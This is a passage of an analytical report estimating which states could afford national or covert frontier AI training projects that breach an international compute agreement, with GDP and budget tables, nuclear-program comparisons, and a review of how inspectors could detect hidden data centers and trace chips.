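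The cost of the largest data centers has grown more slowly than their computing capacity. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Cost roughly follows power, so the price of matching the largest site rises about 2.3-fold each year. The rest of the growth in capacity comes from better chips, which a state under export controls may not be able to buy.

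Cottier expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should then resume with sites such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which will cost $85.7 billion by the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. A state does not need a site this large to have a frontier project, because the largest sites often serve several companies. Colossus 2, for example, provides computing to Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as to SpaceXAI.

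### How long construction takes

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. It dates the start from visible land clearing or permits, and usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Several of the end dates were still projections, and at least two of these proved optimistic.

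SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October. Epoch AI expected the site to pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, but that happened in about June, 16 months after clearing began instead of 12. Stargate Abilene was due to pass one gigawatt in July 2026 and did so around November. SpaceXAI saved time by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there.

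By Cottier and colleagues' figures, a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. If construction delays keep a one-gigawatt site's hardware in storage for a year, the hardware therefore loses around $7 billion in value. A commercial builder avoids this loss by ordering chips to arrive when the building is ready, but a government that depends on smugglers has to buy chips whenever the smugglers can deliver them.

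### Epoch AI's calculation for a US national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho worked out how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government took charge of private AI computing and spent on the scale of its great projects of the past. Their formula uses the Apollo-era share of GDP, 0.8% or $244 billion a year, rather than the Manhattan Project's 0.4%:

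0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The first 0.8 is the fraction of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips delivering 30% more computing per dollar each year. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price. The 8.64 million seconds are 100 days. The 0.4 is utilization, and the 2 accounts for a number format that doubles the chips' speed.

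Spending the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would yield half as much compute, about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Utilization of 40% is also optimistic compared with the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. At 25% utilization, the larger budget would yield 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Berg and Ho checked the result a second way. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that the country would add about $230 billion worth a year. Together, these would equal 27 million H100s, which they said could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the utilization and number format of their first formula, the same chips would perform 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP in that time. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 500 times the largest training run known at the time of their analysis.

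Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 gigawatts, looks much too low. Colossus 2 gets 1.18 million H100-equivalents from each gigawatt of IT power, so 27 million H100-equivalents would need 23 gigawatts. Even at the efficiency projected for Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028, they would need 13.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho probably got their lower figure by multiplying the power by 0.4 to account for utilization, but a chip working at 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its full power.

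The correction hardly changes the cost. Berg and Ho priced 7.4 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at about $8 billion, so 23 gigawatts would cost about $25 billion, or about 3% of a three-year budget of $732 billion. The correction does affect the schedule, because they argued that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 would be enough, and 23 gigawatts is far more.

### What changes for a smaller or sanctioned state

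The formula's result is proportional to the budget, so it is easy to apply to other countries. A state that spent 0.8% of a $500 billion GDP would have $4 billion a year. On the same assumptions, it could carry out a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. That is five times the largest run of mid-2025 and 2,000 times the limit in the draft agreement.

Several of the assumptions would fail, though. In the American calculation, chips improve by 30% a year, but a state that can buy only one old generation would not get that gain. If it also paid twice the normal price, the training run would shrink to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s. The second route starts from hardware that companies already own, so a state whose companies own little could not use it.

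Berg and Ho warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off Nvidia's supply and that a sudden rise in demand would push up prices. They also noted that scaling up requires a series of smaller test runs, which take time no matter how much money is available. A team with no experience of large runs would probably need more test runs.

Domestic chips let China partly get around sanctions. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 81,000 H100-equivalents but needs 170 megawatts, 2.6 times as much power per unit of computing as Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion. Because it assumes the same cost per megawatt at both sites, its estimate also makes Horinger's computing 2.6 times as expensive.

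The cost penalty may be smaller. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction of a 400-megawatt data center at $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. Huawei's best server system costs about $8 million and does nearly twice as much arithmetic as an Nvidia rack. Bernstein prices the Nvidia rack at $3.4 million, so Huawei's system costs at least 18% more for the same amount of arithmetic. But few other states have a company like Huawei.

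Power is a constraint mainly for the larger projects. The smaller state's 107,000 H100s would need about 155 megawatts of IT power, which most countries with a GDP of $500 billion could supply. A 3.3-gigawatt site would be close to the top of the range for a frontier developer in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it would use about 0.25% of the electricity generated in China, 0.5% in the United States, 2.5% in Japan, 5% in France and 9% in the United Kingdom. Delivering that much power to one site is harder than one would expect from the national percentages.

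### Data center investment as a share of GDP

The United States already invests more in AI, relative to GDP, than it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Epoch AI put investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the level before the AI boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) attributes only about 0.8 percentage points of this to AI. The rest is the kind of computing equipment that businesses were already buying before the boom.

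The split is approximate. Epoch AI counts computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend as AI investment, so the AI figure may include some ordinary office equipment.

Forecasts for all of 2026 are higher. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States will account for more than 80% of $800 billion in worldwide spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle and gets $755 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. This total includes spending abroad and on things like Amazon's warehouses.

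US spending on computers and related equipment was still growing at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the buildout could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing share financed by debt.

No other major economy spends nearly as large a share of its GDP on data centers. Roeloffs reports TS Lombard's estimates of 0.7% in Norway and Saudi Arabia, 0.4% in China, 0.2% in the euro area and 0.15% in Canada.

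These shares cover a whole industry that serves customers, so they are a poor guide to what one project would cost. At 0.8% of GDP, American AI investment is about $250 billion a year, roughly ten times the highest estimate above for one frontier developer's R&D compute. Customers pay for part of that sum, and investors finance the rest because they expect more customers. A government project that breached an agreement would have few or no customers, so taxpayers would pay nearly the whole cost.

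A high share doesn't show that a government controls the computing either. Global cloud companies and infrastructure investors are behind a growing number of data centers in emerging economies other than China, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), a report from the IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm. If the host country broke an agreement, those companies could stop supplying chips and software. The government might seize the buildings and the hardware inside, but it would have to pay for any replacements itself.

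## Counting the states that could pay

The table below compares the three yearly AI prices with the GDP of seven states and with what three of those states have paid for nuclear weapons. The GDP figures are 2026 forecasts from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). For North Korea, which the IMF does not cover, the table uses the South Korean central bank's estimate of $25.3 billion for 2024.

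| State | GDP | Nuclear program per year | Catch-up project, $0.5 billion | Frontier developer of 2025, $10 billion | Frontier developer of late 2026, $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.6 trillion | 0.4% (1944) | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| China | $21.5 trillion | – | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| United Kingdom | $4.3 trillion | – | 0.01% | 0.23% | 0.94% |
| South Korea | $2.2 trillion | – | 0.02% | 0.45% | 1.8% |
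| UAE | $661 billion | – | 0.08% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Pakistan | $450 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 0.11% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| North Korea | $25 billion | about 2% (0.4–3.5%) | 2.0% | 40% | 158% |

A project costing 0.12% of US GDP would cost more than North Korea's annual GDP, whichever estimate of its economy is right. As a share of GDP, a catch-up project would cost Pakistan about a quarter of what it spends on nuclear weapons and missiles, but matching a frontier developer of 2025 would cost about five times what it spends on them.

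The nuclear shares are similar because each state built a program that fit its budget. This is harder with frontier AI because the richest companies' spending determines how much it costs to reach the frontier, and a project that spends a tenth as much will usually produce a less capable model.

### The minimum GDP

The smallest economy that could fund a project follows from one division:

minimum GDP = yearly cost ÷ share of GDP that the state will bear

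A state willing to spend 0.4% of GDP on a $10 billion project needs a GDP of at least $10 billion ÷ 0.004, or $2.5 trillion. The table gives the minimum GDP for each combination of price and share of GDP, followed by the number of states with a GDP above it.

| Share of GDP | $0.5 billion a year | $10 billion a year | $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $250 billion: 54 states | $5 trillion: 3 states | $20 trillion: 2 states |
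| 0.4% | $125 billion: 69 states | $2.5 trillion: 10 states | $10 trillion: 2 states |
| 0.5% | $100 billion: 80 states | $2 trillion: 15 states | $8 trillion: 2 states |
| 1% | $50 billion: 98 states | $1 trillion: 22 states | $4 trillion: 6 states |
| 2% | $25 billion: 126 states | $500 billion: 37 states | $2 trillion: 15 states |

The counts include Taiwan but leave out Hong Kong, Macau and Puerto Rico, as well as states for which the IMF has no figure, such as Cuba and Syria. North Korea would barely qualify, and only for the catch-up project at 2%.

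Four of the five shares come from the nuclear programs. The 0.2% share is for Pakistan's nuclear work without missiles, 0.4% is for the Manhattan Project's peak year, 0.5% is the best-supported figure for a determined poor state, and 2% is the weak estimate for North Korea. The fifth share, 1%, is a round number between 0.5% and 2%.

The choice of share matters most for the expensive projects. Raising the share from 0.4% to 2% less than doubles the number of states that could pay for a catch-up project, but it nearly quadruples the number for the $10 billion project and increases the number for the $40 billion project from two to 15. The count therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst takes North Korea or Pakistan as the model for a determined state.

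The ten states that could pay $10 billion at 0.4% are the United States, China, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Russia, Italy and Brazil. Six of them have nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but could not pay that much at 0.4%, and of the three only Israel could at 2%.

Small changes in the data can move several states above or below a GDP threshold. Canada misses the $2.5 trillion threshold by less than 1%, and Denmark misses the $500 billion one by about 0.1%. With World Bank figures for 2025 instead of IMF forecasts for 2026, the number of economies above $2 trillion falls from 15 to 11, because South Korea, Mexico, Australia and Spain drop out. Their GDPs are 9–20% higher in the IMF's figures, far more than a year of real growth could explain, so most of the difference must come from prices and exchange rates. Given this uncertainty,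 the count is better stated as "about a dozen" than as an exact number.

Uncertainty about the price has a similar effect. The range for a frontier developer in late 2026 starts at $17 billion a year, well below $40 billion. A state spending 0.5% of its GDP would need a GDP of at least $3.4 trillion to pay that, which adds Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and France to the United States and China.

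Building a data center instead of renting one does not change the minimums much if the state can spread construction over two years. The $20 billion site that would match Anthropic's research computing in 2025 would cost $10 billion a year, the same as the yearly price in the table, although the state would also have to pay its staff. For late 2026, the capital cost is $54–116 billion, or $27–58 billion a year during construction.

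### Revenue, armies, savings and dollars

A government can spend only what it collects in taxes, borrows or has saved, not its country's whole GDP, and it can buy foreign chips only with foreign currency. GDP can also be a poor measure of the economy. Ireland is one of the 37 states in the table with a GDP above $500 billion, but much of that is profit that foreign companies book there. Ireland's statisticians publish a measure of national income that removes most of this distortion and comes to less than 60% of GDP. By that measure, Ireland would drop off the list.

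Projects that cost the same share of GDP can take very different shares of government revenue. France's government collects about half of GDP, so a project costing 0.4% of GDP would take 0.8% of its revenue. Pakistan's government collects about 15% of GDP, so a project costing 0.4% of GDP would take 2.7% of its revenue.

A state's military budget may be the best guide to how much it could redirect to a project like a weapons program without new taxes. Pakistan's nuclear program takes about 10% of the country's military budget. If 10% is the limit, a state needs a military budget of $5 billion for the catch-up project, $100 billion for the frontier project of 2025 and $400 billion for that of late 2026. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, roughly 40 states spent $5 billion or more on their militaries in 2024, three spent more than $100 billion (the United States,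 China and Russia), and only the United States spent more than $400 billion. This test is stricter than the GDP test at 0.4%, which 69, ten and two states pass for the same three projects. It also favors states with large armies, which is reasonable if the question is which states might be determined enough to defy an agreement, but it would exclude a rich state with a small army and large savings.

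The UAE and Pakistan show how much the choice of test can matter. Pakistan's economy is about two-thirds the size of the UAE's, so the two look fairly close on GDP. The table compares the $10 billion price with each measure. The amounts other than GDP are approximate and mostly date from 2024 or 2025.

| Measure | UAE | $10 billion as a share | Pakistan | $10 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
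| GDP | $661 billion | 1.5% | $450 billion | 2.2% |
| Government revenue | $150 billion | 7% | $70 billion | 14% |
| Military budget | $23 billion (2014) | 43% | $15 billion | 67% |
| Sovereign wealth | $1.7 trillion | 0.6% | very little | – |
| Central bank reserves | $250 billion | 4% | $15 billion | 67% |

The military spending figures are the least reliable. The Stockholm institute's last published estimate for the UAE is for 2014, and the figure for Pakistan is inferred from ICAN's estimate of its nuclear spending. The sovereign wealth figure for the UAE covers only the funds of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates.

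Pakistan could not pay $10 billion a year in practice. Interest on the public debt has recently taken around half of its government's revenue. In 2024 it needed a $7 billion IMF loan program, spread over about three years, and one year of the AI project would cost more than the entire loan. Foreign currency would be an even bigger problem, because about $14 billion of the $20 billion site would go on servers and networks, almost all of them imported, and that would use up nearly all of Pakistan's reserves. Pakistan could pay for the catch-up project, though with difficulty. It would take about 3% of the military budget, a third of what the nuclear program takes, and the hardware for a $1.2 billion site would cost around $0.8 billion in foreign currency.

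The UAE, by contrast, could pay for any of the three projects. At a 5% annual return, Abu Dhabi's funds would earn $85 billion a year, twice the price of the most expensive project. The GDP test at 2% would rule out the UAE for that project, so GDP can be a badly misleading measure of what a state with large savings can pay.

Those savings are less useful to a state that openly breaks an agreement. Sovereign wealth funds hold most of their assets abroad, often in the countries that would enforce the agreement, and some of their holdings take years to sell. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. A state planning to break an agreement openly would have to bring its money home, or spend it on chips, before anyone noticed the plan.

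### What governments spend on AI now

Actual budgets are far below what governments could pay by these tests. As of June 2026, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), listed 184 government-backed projects that aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. The UAE and Japan accounted for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeded a few hundred million dollars.

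Although 69 states could pay $0.5 billion a year at a share of 0.4%, most governments with AI programs have not disclosed that much in total across all their projects and years. Even these totals overstate what governments have spent, because CNAS counts announced plans and signed contracts along with money already spent.

The projects are also modest. They span 67 countries, but 40% of those countries back only one project, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, and all of these models lag far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

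South Korea illustrates the gap between what a state could spend and what it does spend. At 0.4% of GDP, it could spend $9 billion a year. A group led by the phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, one of the country's flagship national models, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is 1.8–2.7 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek used for V3, and would cost about $4–8 million at $2–3 per chip-hour. Even if experiments and failed runs cost ten times as much, the computing would take less than 1% of the $9 billion.

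Estimates of AI investment by the UAE vary widely depending on what they include. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) puts private AI investment there at $4 billion from 2013 to 2025, excluding government-backed funding. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the country has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. That is around $60 billion a year, or 9% of GDP, and more than the highest of the three AI prices.

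The $148 billion has not produced a frontier model. The UAE has its own Falcon family of models, but much of the money paid for stakes in foreign companies or for data centers that others will use. Announced budgets can also be a poor guide to computing power. CNAS lists a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about $83,000 per chip, including servers and the building, 4,000 chips cost about $330 million. The rest of the budget probably covers software and services for the whole government.

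Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion to reach 2,200 megawatts of data center capacity, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is $45 billion per gigawatt, which is within the usual range, so the price is realistic. Spread over five years, the spending would equal 1.5% of Saudi GDP a year. But HUMAIN would need paying customers, and a project that breached an agreement would not have them.

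The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources, including money for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. With chips like those at Colossus 2, five such sites would cost about $41 billion and provide 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 alone has. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that no construction had begun more than a year after the EU announced the program. It also estimated that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined had less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle.

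In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht found that most national plans of 2025 aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents but didn't convincingly explain what the chips were for. At current prices, the hardware and buildings for such a plan would cost $3–16 billion. Even the largest of these plans would fall short of Anthropic's research computing in 2025, which was equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s.

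Low spending is weak evidence of low ability. Most of these governments can buy access to American models, so they have had little reason to build their own. Even the US government spent only about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investors paid for the frontier projects in the United States. But the budgets do show that almost no state outside the United States and China has a large project that it could quietly convert into a frontier one.

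### Could a middle power reach the frontier?

The argument over whether smaller states can afford frontier AI intensified in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Writers on all sides are mainly thinking of American allies that want a secure supply of AI. Their arguments about cost also apply to states that want to break an agreement, but their political arguments often don't.

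Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, take the most pessimistic view. They consider frontier training out of reach for states with little existing capability because it requires billions of dollars a year, gigawatts of power and a research workforce that a country can't hire all at once. They also argue that only the United States and China are on a credible path to an independent frontier model. Belfield (2024) had predicted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only the richest companies and states would be able to afford frontier training runs if cost trends continued.

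On money alone, both claims hold for most of the world. Even if states spent 2% of GDP, four-fifths of them could not afford $10 billion a year. At 0.4% of GDP, only the United States and China could afford $40 billion, as Belfield's prediction would suggest. But 10 to 37 states could pay $10 billion, and for them Woodward and Rogoyski's case depends on people and power. It is convincing for Bangladesh and the Philippines but much less so for Japan, France or the United Kingdom. Bangladesh and the Philippines both exceed the $500 billion GDP minimum, but neither has a company that has trained a large model near the frontier.

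Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars instead. That would pay for data centers to run existing models, work to adapt those models to local languages, and staff who can test them. This is sensible advice for a government that wants cyber defenses, but it would not persuade one that wants a frontier model for the same reasons North Korea wanted a bomb.

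Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, is unusual in estimating the full cost of building a frontier AI developer. He estimates that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own, and judges that no government could fund it alone. He calls the figures informed guesses that may be far off.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and their data centers | 275–300 |
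| Payments to win public support, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing at the start | 25 |
| Electricity, grid and power plants | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

This comes to $125 billion a year, three times the highest price in the first table, mainly because Leicht's project is meant to match the frontier several years from now. Its data centers would draw 5–6 gigawatts, while matching Anthropic's research computing in late 2026 takes 1.4–3.1 gigawatts.

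A state that broke an agreement could leave out some of these items, since it might not need to win over its voters or buy companies. Leicht also assumes the project would have to lure staff from American developers. He budgets $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year, which is ten times what Cottier and colleagues assumed. If the state paid 3,000 people $330,000 each per year and skipped the subsidies and acquisitions, the total would fall to $320–345 billion, or $80–86 billion a year. At 2% of GDP, that requires an economy of at least $4 trillion, which six states have. At 0.5%, only the United States and China could pay. The saving on staff is doubtful, though, because Leicht wants to hire people from the leading developers for the methods they would bring.

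Leicht's claim that no government could pay alone is more a political judgment than an economic one. His $125 billion a year is 2.3% of Germany's GDP and 2.9% of the United Kingdom's. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise their core defense spending to 3.5% of GDP, so rich democracies will consider spending this much when they feel threatened. Leicht compares the cost to special debt packages that Germany has already taken on. He is probably right about South Korea, where the cost would be 5.6% of GDP. He also wants a coalition because he thinks a single country could not withstand American pressure, a problem that more money would not solve.

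Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of following the leaders at a distance. He thinks a state that can buy access to the best models doesn't need a slightly worse one of its own, and that a slightly worse one won't protect a state that can't. This reasoning doesn't apply to an arms-control agreement. Inspectors would worry about any model above a dangerous level of ability, even if it ranked tenth in the world, so the cost of catching up matters to them in a way it doesn't to Leicht.

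Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so partners can split the cost and each use the full model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, applies this reasoning to "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI talent and computing power. It argues that none of these states could sustain a frontier program alone without something like a wartime economy, but that a group of them could.

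The GDP figures support the second half of this argument more than the first. Spending $40 billion a year would take 0.4% of the combined $10.3 trillion GDP of the United Kingdom, France and Canada, or less than 0.2% of the EU's GDP. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and even his $500 billion would cost them 0.46% of their combined GDP a year, just above the Manhattan Project's peak share. But the United Kingdom alone could cover the $40 billion with 0.94% of its GDP, a heavy burden but well under half of what it spends on defense and far from a war economy.

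Abecassis and colleagues also project the cost of the leading training run and of the leading cluster:

| Year | Training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training run column leaves out the cost of experiments, so on its own it makes the frontier look affordable for dozens of states. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, total R&D compute cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as the final training runs. At those ratios, a developer that makes one leading run in 2028 would spend about $29–69 billion on R&D compute that year. The cluster column is already out of date. Colossus 2 alone cost about $47 billion by late 2026, more than twice the projection for 2028, although it serves several companies.

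The blueprint relies on existing and planned public computing, mainly the EU's gigafactories, which it expected to deliver chips by 2027. The five gigafactories, none of which exists yet, would together have about 1.1 gigawatts of IT power. That would comfortably match Anthropic's research computing in 2025 but not in late 2026. The blueprint acknowledges that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up.

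They are also optimistic about the supply of researchers, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries years ago and now work for American developers. These researchers would have to be persuaded to return, so fewer than 87 are available.

Pooling would be less useful to states that intend to break an agreement. Russia could pay $11.4 billion a year at 0.4% of GDP. Adding Iran and North Korea, whose economies are much smaller, would raise that to only $12.8 billion. Several governments would also have to keep a covert project secret. Pooling is most useful to rich democracies, which could have the money and the engineers but would find it hardest to hide a project.

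### Usable models for a few million dollars

Some researchers have asked what a middle-income country could train short of a frontier model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost for Brazil and Mexico of training a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3. It assumes a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and compares two types of chip, the H100 and the older A100, over 90 and 150 days. Hardware and electricity would cost $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s. The A100 total is higher because each chip does so much less work that a country would need about six times as many. All of these costs are below the $52 million that the researchers set as a realistic ceiling, based on the first-year budget of a Mexican public internet project.

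These figures are too low. By the study's formula, the training run takes about 350 H100s for 90 days, or 750,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek needed 2.79 million chip-hours, 3.7 times as many, for the model that the study uses as its benchmark. The researchers assumed that the chips would run at 55% of their maximum speed, which few developers achieve. At DeepSeek's actual efficiency, the H100 options would cost about $31–51 million, very close to the ceiling. The results for Brazil also seem to leave out the 16% import duty that the researchers said they included. The estimate excludes staff, experiments and failed runs, as does DeepSeek's famous figure.

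Even $51 million is a tenth of the yearly price of the catch-up project and well within the means of both countries. A state spending 0.4% of GDP could cover it in a year with an economy of only $13 billion, such as Togo's. The result would not be a frontier model, but Malagon and colleagues want models that are good enough for schools, courts and public offices. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is still three times the size that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban. Far more states could afford to break that limit than to build a frontier model.

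## How secrecy and export controls change the cost

The counts so far assume that a state can buy as much computing as it can afford and use it openly. A state that breaks an agreement can rarely do both. If it hides the project, inspectors would probably notice any site with more than about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size costs $3–6 billion, which more than 50 states could afford. If it works openly, other states can refuse to sell it chips. In late 2026, Chinese resellers were asking five to six times the American price for banned Nvidia servers, and they had few to sell.

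### What inspectors can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) estimates how small a data center must be for inspectors to miss it. Without concealment, a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state actively conceals its data centers, inspectors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger sites in that range would be difficult to hide.

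The best clue that a building is a data center is its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out in satellite images. Smaller data centers are harder to identify because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

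Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts, even if cryptocurrency mines and factories with similar power use were included, but not every site above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, which tested a program for finding data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The largest site it missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

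Heat and power use can reveal a secret data center, so more efficient chips let a state do more computing without becoming easier to find. Ten megawatts of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, and would support about 20,000 at the efficiency projected for Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028.

### What a hidden site costs and can train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. At 25% utilization, 10,000 of them could perform this much computation in a year:

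10,000 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 8 × 10^25 FLOP

The table shows the same calculation for other sizes. The lower cost is for recent Nvidia chips and the higher one is for H100s. Both costs assume normal prices and include the building. The last column compares a year's computation with the largest training run known in mid-2025, about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Capital cost | FLOP in a year | Compared with the largest run of mid-2025 |
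|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $33–55 million | 8 × 10^24 | 2% |
| 10,000 | $0.33–0.55 billion | 8 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 100,000 | $3.3–5.5 billion | 8 × 10^26 | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 | $33–55 billion | 8 × 10^27 | 20 times |

A single run could use these totals only if the developers did no experiments. If they divided their computing as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, final runs would get 10–23% of it. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then complete a final run of about 0.8–1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 20–45% of the mid-2025 record. Even the smallest site in the table could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a few months.

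Frontier AI projects use far more computing power than they did in mid-2025. By the estimates in the section on data centers, Anthropic's research computing in late 2026 is equivalent to 1.6–3.6 million H100s, so a hidden site with 100,000 would have 3–6% as much. A covert frontier project therefore looks very unlikely except in a state that already has a huge stock of chips.

A covert catch-up project is much more plausible. MiniMax and Z.ai's 2025 spending would pay for about 33 megawatts, or 23,000 to 38,000 H100-equivalents depending on the chip. That is well within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors cannot rule out.

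Cost would not much narrow the list of countries that might be running a secret AI project. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents costs about $0.9 billion a year if the hardware lasts four years. Staff and other expenses add $0.2 billion, roughly what the two Chinese companies spent, for a total of $1.1 billion. A country spending 0.5% of its GDP on the project would need an economy of $220 billion, and 54 countries have economies above $250 billion. At the same share of GDP, China could pay for nearly a hundred such projects, although it would have to keep them all secret.

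### Tracing chips and people

Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of starting with buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several data centers. They warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. If so, a state's ability to train in secret depends on how many chips it has hidden in total, and a limit on the size of a single site would not reliably prevent a large run.

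Public records already identify the owners of most AI chips. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI didn't link to a named owner, which would leave about a million with no known owner.

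They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a single state would need to have acquired every missing chip in the world to reach it. But a tenth of those chips would be enough for the 100,000-chip site in the table. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

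People are the other source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Governments could use three of them almost immediately: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. The other three rely on technology in or attached to the chips. They need more research before governments can depend on them, and a monitoring device on a declared chip can't directly reveal an undeclared one.

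Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US financial regulator's program, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. There are also fairly few people to watch, as Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. Even so, he expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that leave a notable physical footprint.

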